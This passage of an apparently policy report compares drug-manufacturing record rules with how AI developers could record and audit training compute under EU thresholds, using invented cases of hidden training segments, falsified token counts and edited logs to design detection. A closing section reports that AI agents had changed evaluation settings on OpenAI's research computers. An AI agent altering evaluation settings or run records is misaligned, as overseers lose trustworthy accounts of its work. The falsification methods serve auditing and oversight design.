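That change is a good reason to record each activity separately instead of keeping one running total under today's rules. Drug law defines an ingredient to include substances that may not appear in the finished product, such as a solvent that evaporates, so the firm has to record the solvent. A developer could follow this precedent by recording the teacher but leaving its training out of the total. If the Commission later decided to include teachers, the developer could recalculate the total.

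The Commission expects to revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and says the list of exclusions may change. It does not seem to have revised them yet. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

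It is unclear whether the compute total should include steps abandoned in a rollback. The guidelines exclude compute that helps only through lessons learnt by people, which might cover abandoned steps, but they don't mention rollbacks. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded branches, though they have in mind experiments that never became part of the final model. A developer that recorded abandoned steps separately could supply the total with or without them.

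### Tracing one released model

An invented example shows what the parent entries do. A developer pre-trains a base model with 100 billion parameters, then trains one copy further on mathematics and another on code. The developer merges the two copies and fine-tunes the result for release. Some of the mathematics text comes from an older in-house model with 400 billion parameters, which generated 1.5 trillion tokens. The developer kept 0.3 trillion of them and never published the text.

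The Commission approximates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Generating text takes about two, because it doesn't involve adjusting the model's parameters.

| Record | Parent | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Generated text | Older in-house model | 1.5 trillion written, 0.3 trillion kept | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Mathematics | Base, with generated text as data | 1.5 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 |
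| Code | Base | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Merge | Mathematics and Code | None | Negligible |
| Release | Merge | 0.1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 |

An inspector would start with the released model and trace its parents back. The release run alone used 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. The merge combined the models from two runs, both of which trace back to the same base. With the base counted once, training comes to 9.36 × 10^24 FLOP. If the mathematics and code records each gave a cumulative total without identifying their common parent, someone could count the base twice and get 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP.

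The mathematics record also leads to the generated text. Under the guidelines, all 1.5 trillion tokens count, including the discarded ones, so total compute rises to 1.06 × 10^25 and crosses the European threshold. If the developer had recorded only the tokens it kept, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generated text. Casper and colleagues would add the compute used to train the older model, which could easily exceed everything else combined.

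The guidelines permit a margin of error of 30 per cent, which is larger than the gap between some of these totals, so a good lineage record won't always be enough to determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. It prevents much larger errors, such as omitting the base model or counting it twice. It also records the assumptions behind the estimate, which the Commission expects developers to document.

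Erben and colleagues would reduce the paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20 per cent of the total compute. That is sensible for a model far from the threshold, but for a model close to it, the allowance could hide whether the threshold has been crossed. A developer that tracked 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and left out a little under 20 per cent of the total would have used almost 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

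### What developers record and publish

Many developers already use experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. They can save a run's configuration, code version, results and hardware use, and can link a dataset or checkpoint to the run that produced it. These trackers could therefore supply much of the run record. But a tracker contains only what a team chooses to send to it, and a team can use it for one stage of training and not the next.

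The voluntary EU code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form for developers of general-purpose models. Developers use it to report the training time, the amount of compute and how they measured the compute. They also list any models they modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, but only if those models were already on the market. In the invented example, the base, the mathematics model and the code model would all be missing from the form because the developer never released them. Signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after they place the model on the market.

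Ten years is longer than most drug records have to be kept, but the starting date is a weakness because an unreleased base model never gets one of its own. A developer could also build a new model from an older one in the ninth year, when the older model's documentation would be due for deletion a year later. The drug rule for ingredients avoids the second problem by starting the period with the last product.

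The industry submission argued that developers should update the regulator's form only for a distinct model, not for every minor version, because the extra work could discourage safety improvements and expose sensitive data. That is reasonable for the form, but the argument has less force for the internal run record, which software could produce automatically and the developer would hand over only on request.

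Some open projects publish far more. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia series, along with the means to reconstruct the order of the training data. Ai2 publishes data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. These projects show that detailed lineage records are practical, at least for organisations that want to publish them. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so its developers had far less to track than a frontier company does.

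### Two models with disputed origins

In 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The team presented it as their own extension of Meta's Llama 3 and said it had cost less than $500 to train. Other developers noticed that its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters on bamboo slips, an ability that the Chinese team had developed with its own unpublished data. The Stanford students apologised and withdrew the model.

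A truthful lineage record would have named MiniCPM as the parent and shown that most of the work was done before the team spent its $500. A dishonest team could have left the parent out, but it would then have had to explain how the model learned to read bamboo slips when no recorded run had used pictures of them. To invent such a run, the team would have needed a dataset, a cluster and a few days of plausible logs.

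The other case involves incomplete accounting more than a false claim about a model's origins. People widely quoted a training budget of $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the training of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek distilled as part of making V3. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research, so the people who treated it as the cost of the whole project bear much of the blame.

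V3 and R1 each look like the other's parent because DeepSeek also built R1 from V3's base model. Checkpoint identifiers would make the order clear. The V3 base came first, a model from the R1 series came from it, and the finished V3 was trained on that model's outputs. The record would also separate the compute used to train the teacher, which the European rules leave out of the total, from the compute used to generate private data, which they count.

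### Departures from the plan

AI researchers might object that they can't follow a fixed recipe. They often don't know that a learning rate won't work until the run goes wrong, and a developer that had to stop and seek approval for every change could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. The logbook that Meta published for its OPT-175B model shows that engineers repeatedly restarted the run and changed its settings.

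Drug rules are less rigid than this objection implies. Under § 211.100 in the eCFR, a firm may depart from its written procedures, but it must record and justify the departure. The master record can allow reasonable variations in an ingredient's weight if it includes a justification. A firm can exceed a time limit if that does not compromise the product's quality. It can also reprocess a failed batch under written procedures with the agreement of the quality unit, which approves or rejects batches.

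A run plan could work the same way. It might allow engineers to change the learning rate within a stated range, or return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss rises sharply, with only a short entry for each change. For anything outside the plan, such as a new dataset or twice as many tokens, they would also record the reason and who approved it. The burden should be lighter than in a drug factory, where someone has to find out whether a departure harmed the medicine. A regulator counting compute only needs to know what the engineers did, not whether it was a good decision.

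Exploratory work is harder to write rules for. The FDA exempts most drugs for phase 1 trials, the first small trials in people, from the detailed rules in part 211, and AI developers could ask for similar relief for small experiments. But a developer may not know in advance which experiment will turn into a product, and if an experimental checkpoint becomes the parent of a released model, someone will need its record. A sensible compromise would be to have software save a few fields for every run, such as the parent, data, chips and times, and to require an approved plan only for runs above a certain size.

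The industry submission's complaint about synthetic data is harder to answer. It argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture. A developer rarely uses an entire generated dataset, and the submission calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the part used.

The Commission's rule avoids some of this difficulty by counting discarded samples. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, so nobody has to work out the share that belongs to the ten. But the guidelines exclude failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. In the invented example, the developer could describe the 1.2 trillion rejected tokens as a failed experiment and bring the total back below the threshold. To rule that out, an inspector would need to see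 that the rejected and accepted tokens came from the same job.

A drug firm's inventory records make this kind of connection by linking each lot of an ingredient to every batch that used it. A developer could attach a job identifier to each generated file and keep the identifier when filtering the text or mixing it with other data. That seems feasible for new data. The submission is probably right about old collections that several teams have already filtered and combined. For those, the developer would have to make an estimate and document its method.

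The guidelines also leave open how to count shared data. Suppose a developer generates a huge collection for twenty models, and one of them trains on a hundredth of it. Counting the whole collection towards that model seems excessive, because the developer did not generate the rest in order to select that hundredth. The Commission's example of 100 samples does not settle this. A record of which models used which files would at least allow a regulator to choose a rule and apply it consistently.

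## Reconciling quantities: from drug yield to chip-hours

A developer could keep excellent records of its declared training runs while leaving a run it wants to hide unrecorded. Drug regulators similarly worry about unrecorded batches and discarded test results. They address this partly through reconciliation, which means comparing the quantity that went into a process with the quantity the firm can account for, and explaining any difference. The method could suit AI training because every training step occupies a countable number of chips for a measurable time.

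### How drug firms account for what they use

The simplest comparison is between a batch's actual yield and the waste-free theoretical yield in its master record. Under § 211.103 in the eCFR, a firm must calculate actual yield as a percentage of theoretical yield at the end of each appropriate phase of production, and a second person must verify the calculation.

Suppose 500 kilograms of powder should make 2 million tablets, and the master record allows a yield between 95 and 101 per cent. If the factory makes 1.94 million, the yield is 97 per cent and needs no investigation. But if a worker throws away a drum of 150,000 spoiled tablets without recording it, the count falls to 1.79 million, or 89.5 per cent, and the firm must find out why. It must also investigate a yield above the range. At 103 per cent, the factory has made more tablets than the recorded ingredients should produce, so somebody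 probably weighed an ingredient wrongly or added material without recording it.

Ingredient stocks provide another check, since § 211.184 requires the firm to reconcile its use of each lot. If it received 1,000 kilograms of an ingredient and its batch records account for 800, then 200 should remain in stock. If only 150 remain, the missing 50 kilograms may have gone into an unrecorded batch. An inspector can notice the discrepancy without already suspecting that such a batch exists.

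Firms also count labels, because a stray label could end up on the wrong medicine. If a packaging line receives 100,000 labels, uses 98,000 and returns 1,500, 500 are missing. Section 211.125 requires an investigation when the discrepancy falls outside narrow limits the firm set in advance from its operating history. The rule waives the count for some kinds of label if a machine examines every item for correct labelling. Nobody can measure a finished model's training compute by examining the model, so counting would matter more for AI developers than for a packaging line.

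The FDA suggests that firms also issue blank forms in numbered sets and reconcile each set afterwards, so an analyst who receives ten worksheets has to account for all ten. If one contains a mistake, the firm keeps it with a written reason for replacing it. This means an analyst can't simply throw away a worksheet that records a failed test.

These counts would achieve little if a firm could ignore the result. Section 211.192 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Production record review*, requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy, even if the firm has already distributed the batch. The investigation must extend to other batches and products that the problem may have affected, and the firm must record its conclusions and follow-up. The firm therefore has to explain a gap even if the FDA hasn't proved that anyone lied. Someone who leaves a batch out of the records must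 also falsify the stock records or invent an explanation good enough to survive the investigation.

### Two formulas for training compute

The European Commission's guidelines give two formulas for training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the time in seconds. H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results.

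In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation of that peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hours came from the model's published description, but the Commission assumed the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Across that range, the total would be between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

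Peak speed can cause errors too, since it depends on number format. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally whatever the format. A developer that measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak but put the 16-bit peak into the formula would report about half the true figure.

The other formula starts from the model and its data:

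C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed in training. Working out how to adjust the parameters accounts for about four of the six operations. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the parameters active for each token.

One model in the Commission's examples was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this usually makes little difference. Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

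The hardware and model formulas agree less closely with each other. Erben and colleagues report that the two differ by an average factor of about 1.4 (±0.68) across 23 models in data from the research group Epoch AI, and the gap can reach a factor of two.

The Commission lets developers choose their estimation method. It allows a 30 per cent margin on the reported figure because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training has finished. Developers judge for themselves whether their estimate falls within that margin. The margin is the same for every developer, however good its measurements, whereas a drug firm must derive its label limits from its own history.

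### A missing segment that looks like an honest error

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the model formula. The developer uses 16,384 H100 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes 21.4 days, or 8.43 million chip-hours.

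The developer then leaves a segment of 2 trillion tokens out of its account. It reports 8 trillion tokens and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. If it also leaves out the 4.3 days the chips spent on the segment, the hardware formula gives the same FLOP figure.

The missing 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP is 25 per cent of the reported figure, which is within the 30 per cent margin, so it looks like permitted error. The developer might even argue that its report complies. That argument would be poor, because the margin is for difficulties in estimating and the segment plainly counts towards the total. But the Commission could hardly object on these grounds unless it already knew about the missing segment.

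Comparing the two formulas would not reveal the segment even if the developer falsified only the token count. The unfalsified hardware estimate would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the falsified model estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. They differ by a factor of 1.25, which is less than the average difference across the 23 models.

Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that is closer to the lower figure. Here it would be about 1.07 × 10^25, just over the threshold, so the developer would have to falsify the hardware estimate as well. But the guidelines require only one estimate, and this developer would choose the token count.

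### A ledger of chip-hours

A developer could reconcile its chip-hours before converting any of them into FLOP, because chip-hours can be counted, like tablets or labels, while a FLOP total is an estimate with a wide margin. The table shows an invented ledger for a 30-day month in which the developer from the example had the same 16,384 chips throughout.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Records to compare |
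|---|---|---|
| Available | 11.80 | Chip purchases, cloud contracts and bills |
| Idle or under repair | 0.60 | Scheduler logs, repair records, electricity |
| Serving users | 1.10 | Customers' usage and bills |
| Research | 1.20 | Scheduler logs, experiment trackers, saved results |
| Failed jobs and abandoned steps | 0.47 | Error logs and restart entries |
| Released model's lineage | 6.74 | Run records |
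| No run attached | 1.69 | None |

The last row, the missing segment, makes up about 14 per cent of the available hours. Under a rule like § 211.192, the developer would have to explain it. The explanation might be innocent, such as another division borrowing some of the chips for a week without recording it. The investigation would also have to cover other models trained on the same cluster, because the hours could have been used for any of them.

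Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar idea for treaties in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre could keep a registry of what its chips did, let others verify it, and show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. They focus on governments checking each other, but note that many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation.

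In the example, the unexplained hours would pass their test, because a separate run of 10^25 FLOP at the same speed would need about 7 million chip-hours and only 1.69 million are unexplained. But the declared model is 4 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, and 0.28 million more chip-hours would be enough to cross it. To catch an under-reported run, a regulator would have to check whether the unexplained hours could push any declared model over the threshold.

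That affects how large a gap the rules should allow. For this cluster, a limit of 2 per cent of available hours would be 0.24 million chip-hours, slightly too few to take the model over the threshold. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same 2 per cent would be 1.44 million chip-hours a month, enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit in chip-hours would probably work better than a percentage. The regulator should also add up the gaps from month to month, so that a developer can't hide a long run by spreading it over many months.

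A drug inspector can weigh the ingredients left in storage, but nobody can measure chip-hours after they have been used. The developer would therefore need to record each use as it happened and close the ledger regularly, preferably before it knew which models would end up near a threshold.

Such a ledger need not track each chip. Erben and colleagues warn that some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would make individual logs unwieldy to submit. They suggest that regulators accept aggregates, such as the average number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. Aggregates would be enough for the ledger, as long as they cover everything the cluster did. In the example, aggregates for the declared run alone would show nothing wrong.

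Many developers probably have most of the data already. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies have built internal systems to track compute by project, and that the main cloud companies offer their customers tools to do the same. But it found no generally accepted standard, and says that practice can differ even between divisions of one company. CSET contrasts this with financial accounting, where a company can use several banks and still combine all its accounts in one set of books. Without common categories for compute, one team might record a crashed training job as research and another as a failure, which would make the ledger hard to audit.

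### Checking the ledger from outside

The developer could most easily remove the gap by understating the total chip-hours available. If it claimed only 10.11 million, the ledger would balance. A cloud company's bill would expose the false total, because the company charges for the machines a customer reserves and how long it keeps them, and the customer can't easily alter those records.

The hardware gives some indication of what the chips were doing, which the bill does not show. Erben and colleagues point out that a customer who has used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough has probably carried out a large training run. The cloud company's monitoring data may also show how busy the chips were and how much data passed between them. Since many data centres are outside Europe, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for this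 data and offer it as proof of compliance. An honest developer close to the threshold would have good reason to do so.

Scheduler logs are more specific. The missing segment would appear as a job that occupied all 16,384 chips for more than four days, which is hard to mistake for a collection of small experiments. These logs are much stronger evidence if the cloud company runs the scheduler, because a developer that runs its own scheduler can edit the logs.

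Electricity use could help expose hours falsely listed as idle, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones. If each busy chip needed 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the missing segment would have consumed about 2 gigawatt-hours. It is much harder to tell from electricity alone what kind of work the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. A company has fewer resources, but training and large experiments can look very similar on a meter.

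The developer's financial accounts provide a further check. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can reveal errors or fraud in the other. They note that when a developer buys services from another company, the amount of compute may be uncertain but the cost is clear and auditable. Payments to a cloud company that are missing from the ledger would therefore be worth investigating.

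### How a false ledger could still balance

The developer might move the 1.69 million hours to another row, but attributing them to failures would not be very convincing. During Meta's Llama 3 training, a chip failed about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent. The developer in the example would have to blame failures for a fifth of its run.

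Recording the hours as research would be much more effective. The jobs really ran, so the bills, electricity use and most of the scheduler data would match the ledger. The research row would rise from 1.20 million to 2.89 million chip-hours, which might look odd beside earlier months, but research use varies more than a factory's use of labels. Shared chips could make job classifications harder to check, because utilisation figures do not separate two jobs running on the same chip. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is probably rare in the largest training runs.

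The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would make it harder for a developer to maintain a false research label. The developer would describe each activity's purpose, show how it calculated the compute and justify any exemption. An inspector could ask to see the checkpoints that the largest research jobs started from and produced. If a job started from a checkpoint from the released model's run, and that run later continued from the job's output, the job is part of the model's lineage even if the developer labelled it research.

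A developer could also train the missing segment on another company's cloud. The first cluster's ledger would then balance without being falsified, because the segment's chip-hours were used elsewhere. To detect this, a regulator would need a ledger covering all the developer's suppliers, and some assurance that the list of suppliers was complete. Comparable reports from every cloud company and records of payments would help. Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators map large clusters and their owners, using public information and perhaps reports of large chip sales.

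If the developer owns its cloud, the bill is only an internal document, but the chip manufacturer still has a record of how many chips it sold, and the electricity supplier has a record of how much power the site used. These records could confirm the available chip-hours and roughly how busy the cluster was, but not which model the chips were training.

The developer could avoid hiding any hours by assigning all 8.43 million to the released model and reporting a utilisation of 32 per cent instead of 40. The hardware formula would then give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as the one calculated from the false token count. The ledger would have no gap, every bill would match, and 32 per cent is well within the typical range.

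Asking how the developer measured utilisation may not help, because developers often calculate it from the number of tokens the model processed per second. If the log leaves out a fifth of the tokens, the calculation gives 32 per cent instead of 40. The two formulas then agree only because both use the same false token count.

An inspector would need a measure of speed that does not depend on the disputed log. It could come from other runs on the same cluster, a short demonstration with the same model and settings, or counts recorded by the chips. Suppose a demonstration reaches 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At that speed, 8.43 million chip-hours have a theoretical yield of 10 trillion tokens, but the developer has declared 8 trillion, a yield of 80 per cent. A drug firm with that yield would usually have to explain the shortfall. The AI developer could try to avoid explaining it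 by slowing the demonstration, but it would then have to match the slower speed in every other run the inspector examined.

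## Audit trails, individual accounts and time stamps

All the checks on chip-hours rely on logs that somebody at the developer can usually edit. Drug regulators faced the same problem when laboratories and factories moved from paper to software, and they responded mainly by requiring audit trails. An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped log that the computer automatically updates whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. It keeps the old figure and identifies whoever changed it, but it does not prevent the change.

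### What an entry contains

The American requirement is in part 11 of title 21, which covers electronic records and signatures. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires the system itself to log the date and time whenever a user adds, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The firm must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record, and the FDA may read and copy it.

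The audit-trail clause of 21 CFR Part 11, §11.10(e), has been in force since 1997. Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements in the industry's software, because many firms think logging who changed what and when is enough to comply.

The clause does not mention the reason for a change, but later guidance does. For a chromatography run, the FDA expects the trail to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings the software used to measure the peaks, and details of any reprocessing. The firm should also document why it reprocessed the data. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) adds the old and new values and the name of anyone who authorised the change.

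Some audit trails track changes to data, such as a test result. Others track actions on whole files or on the system, such as deleting a file or trying to log in. A developer would need both kinds for its training records. If a tracker recorded every change to a run's settings but not the deletion of the run, someone could hide a change by deleting the whole run.

Each entry should also carry the actual time of the event. In a PIC/S example, a worker adds four ingredients to a mixing vessel. If the order matters, the software should record each addition separately, with its own time stamp. If it gives all four the same time, or writes an entry only after the last one, nobody can check the order.

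### Accounts, administrators and reviewers

An entry can identify a person only if that person has their own account. The FDA accepts read-only shared accounts for viewing data but not for reviewing records, because the firm must be able to attribute each review to a specific person.

Because system administrators can alter files and settings, the FDA says firms should give this role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. A laboratory manager who was also the administrator could delete a failing result and perhaps the evidence of the deletion. Firms should also keep a list of who has which permissions on each system.

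PIC/S expects firms to keep audit trails switched on and locked at all times. If an administrator can switch one off, the system should automatically record it when they do.

Reviewing the data includes reviewing its audit trail, and the FDA compares this to looking at crossings-out on paper. If the rules say when to review the data, the reviewer must check the trail at the same time. In manufacturing, this means after each significant step and again before the firm releases the batch. Where the rules set no frequency, the firm chooses one based on the risk.

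### One altered chromatography result

Suppose a medicine may contain up to 0.20 per cent of an impurity, and a test gives 0.23. The analyst moves the baseline under the peak, which makes the peak smaller, and the software now calculates 0.18.

In a compliant system, the analyst logs in under her own name, and the software saves the data as soon as the injection finishes. The first result, 0.23, is therefore already in permanent storage when she moves the baseline. The software saves the new result, 0.18, separately and adds an entry to the audit trail with her name, the time, and the old and new settings. She gives baseline drift as the reason for the change. Her account does not allow her to delete the first result or edit the trail, and the administrator whose account might allow it works in another department.

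A second person then reviews both results and the trail before the firm releases the batch. He checks whether the written procedure allows this kind of reprocessing and whether the baseline drifted. The drift may be real, but the FDA says that most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing. If he finds her reason unjustified, the firm has to investigate.

The analyst might instead have watched the peak grow and stopped the machine before it finished. The audit trail would then contain an aborted injection, which the firm would also have to investigate and justify.

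### What the European drafts would add

The EU's current Annex 11 dates from 2011. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* points out that under this version, firms only have to consider audit trails, depending on the risk. The 2025 draft would make them mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data.

The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11* would require software to prompt users for a reason whenever they changed a value. No user could edit the audit trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing could change the trail's settings or the system clock, and each such change would create an entry. People not directly involved in the work would review the trail, normally finishing before the firm released the batch. The firm would also have to be able to produce a complete copy of the trail that people can search and sort, so a flat, locked file would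 not be acceptable.

Much of this was already in the 2021 guidance, but that document is not enforceable. The annex would put it into the guidelines that inspectors use to judge factories.

PIC/S's draft *Chapter 4*, on documentation, would require each firm to define which of its electronic records are raw data. These would include at least all the data behind its quality decisions. The firm would also have to be able to reconstruct the whole calculation behind any figure derived from raw data. An AI developer's compute total is such a figure, and its raw data would be the token counts, chip-hours and model settings.

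The drafts of Chapter 4 and Annex 11, like the AI annex, are not final. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that regulators had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 but still had about 2,900 on Annex 11 to examine in detail. The EMA work plan gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for both. The drafts also need to be made consistent with each other. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems*, the industry body ISPE asks regulators to replace ALCOA+ in Annex 11 with ALCOA++, the version that Chapter 4 uses.

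### One altered token count

An AI developer usually splits the record of a training run among the cluster's scheduler, an experiment tracker and object storage. Object storage is a cloud service for large files, and it holds the logs and checkpoints.

The developer in the earlier example trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and wanted to report 8 trillion. Suppose the run took 625,000 steps of 16 million tokens each. An engineer could falsify the total by changing the recorded number of tokens per step from 16 million to 12.8 million, without editing each of the 625,000 log entries. The total would fall to 8 trillion, and the loss curve would not change.

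In the tracker Weights & Biases, a user with editing rights can change a run's settings after the run has finished. MLflow, another tracker, does not let users overwrite a logged setting, but they can delete the run and create a new one with a false value. The program that creates the new run can supply the start time and the time of each measurement, so the replacement could have the original dates. A basic MLflow server also does not require a login, and it takes the user's name from the computer that sends the data. The name and time on an entry may therefore both be unverified.

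The engineer would also have to replace the settings file in object storage. On Amazon S3, a new file with the same name replaces the old one by default. The checkpoints may contain their own counts of steps and tokens, but he could load each checkpoint, change the counts and save it again.

He probably could not edit the scheduler's records, though whoever administers its database could. Those records would show that the job occupied 16,384 chips for 21.4 days. They would not include a token count, and the developer could explain the long run by reporting low utilisation.

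The table shows how some common systems behave with their usual settings.

| System | What it keeps by default | Who can alter or erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm, a scheduler | User, machines, and start and end of each job | Whoever administers its database |
| MLflow, a tracker | Settings and the history of each measurement | Users can delete a run, and an administrator can then erase it for good |
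| Weights & Biases, a tracker | Settings, measurements and files | Users with editing rights can change settings and delete runs |
| Amazon S3, object storage | The latest version of each file | Anyone with permission to write or delete |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days of administrative actions in an Amazon cloud account | Nobody at the developer |

CloudTrail's event history is the only one of these that the developer can't alter, but it doesn't cover changes to individual files unless the developer sets up extra logging. It would show that someone had changed the permissions on a storage area, but not that someone had replaced the settings file inside it.

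Developers could fix much of this with features that already exist. S3 can keep every version of a file, and its strictest lock prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a version before a set date, unless someone closes the whole cloud account. Weights & Biases offers its enterprise customers audit logs of user actions. A developer could send its run logs to locked storage that a separate team administers, and allow the training program to add records there but not replace them. Storing text logs this way would cost little, but storing checkpoints would cost much more because each can take up terabytes.

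### Hashes, chains and outside time stamps

Locked storage protects a record only while someone reliable controls access to it. Cryptography can detect changes to the record without relying on the storage.

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or a checkpoint of several terabytes. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can recover the file from its hash, so a developer could give a regulator the hash of a checkpoint without exposing the weights to theft.

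Drug regulators already make modest use of hashes. When someone signs an electronic record on paper, the draft Annex 11 suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page, so that a later change to the record would invalidate the signature. It also suggests that firms use a checksum, which is similar to a hash, to check that archived data are intact before they delete the original.

A hash stored next to the file gives little protection, because someone who changes the file can replace the hash too. If the developer signs the hash with a secret key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so outsiders can't replace the hash undetected. But the signature does not protect the record from the developer, who can always sign a new version.

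Chaining links the entries in a log by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 400, the hash in entry 401 no longer matches. They can repair the chain by recomputing the hash in every later entry, which would take an ordinary computer only seconds for 625,000 entries.

The developer loses this option once someone outside holds the latest hash. It could send one each day to a time-stamping authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the hash and the time it arrived. The run of 21.4 days would produce 22 statements. If the developer later changed the number of tokens per step in the first entry, none of the 22 signed hashes would match the log. It could still rewrite entries from the current day, so the interval between time stamps determines how long a record can be altered.

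These methods prove only that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, so a program that under-counted tokens from the start would still produce an intact chain. They work best against people who decide to lie afterwards, for example when a final count is just over a threshold. But developers estimate their compute before training starts, so some would know in advance that they had a reason to lie.

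A developer could also keep two chains for the same run, one true and one false, have both time-stamped, and later present the more convenient one. Registering each run and its first hash with an outsider before training begins would make this harder. A public log that accepts additions but not deletions would also help, because it would show a second chain for the same period. Neither measure would reveal a run that the developer had never registered, and to detect one, a regulator would need the count of chip-hours.

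### Signed models and their provenance

Most practical work on signing has aimed to protect people who download models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of a tool for signing models, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool computes a hash for every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The publisher can use its own key or a service called Sigstore, which links the signature to a verified identity and records it in a public log. Nvidia now signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

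Such a signature shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but not how the publisher trained it. For compute attribution, a manifest would also have to contain the hash of the parent checkpoint, the dataset versions and the run record. In the earlier merged-model example, the release's manifest would point to the merge, which would point to the mathematics and code models, which would both point to the base model. An inspector could follow the hashes without trusting file names. If the developer withheld the base model's record, the inspector would have a hash with no matching record.

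But the developer writes the manifest, so it could falsely name a small model as the parent, and the signature would still be valid. Atlas, a system that researchers at Intel proposed in 2025, is meant to reduce this reliance on the developer's claims. It collects signed records at each stage of a model's development and uses trusted hardware, meaning processors that can sign a statement of which software they are running. That would make it harder to claim that one program ran when another did, but it would not show what happened on machines outside the system.

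### Runs that AI agents launch or change

The drug rules assume that the user who changes a record is a person. AI developers also use agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Some agents can launch training runs and change the runs' settings. OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents had changed evaluation settings on its research computers.

An agent that works under an engineer's login creates the same problem as two analysts who share one. The audit trail will show the engineer's name, and nobody will know whether she or the agent made the change. A single account for all agents would be little better, because hundreds of copies may be running at once. Each running copy should have its own identity, and the record should link that identity to the model version, its instructions and whatever launched it. The developer should cancel the account when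 the task ends, as drug firms should when an employee leaves a role.

Part 11 also requires firms, where appropriate, to check that an instruction comes from a valid source, such as a particular terminal. A developer could similarly reject a command that used an engineer's account but came from a machine that only agents use.

Each entry should also name a responsible person, because software can't answer to an inspector. The draft Chapter 4 similarly makes the firm accountable for the integrity of any record it produces with AI. But naming someone achieves little if that person has to approve 500 changes a day. Under a related provision in the draft Annex 22, a factory that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output should monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. As Pharmaceutical Online points out, most teams have much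 more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

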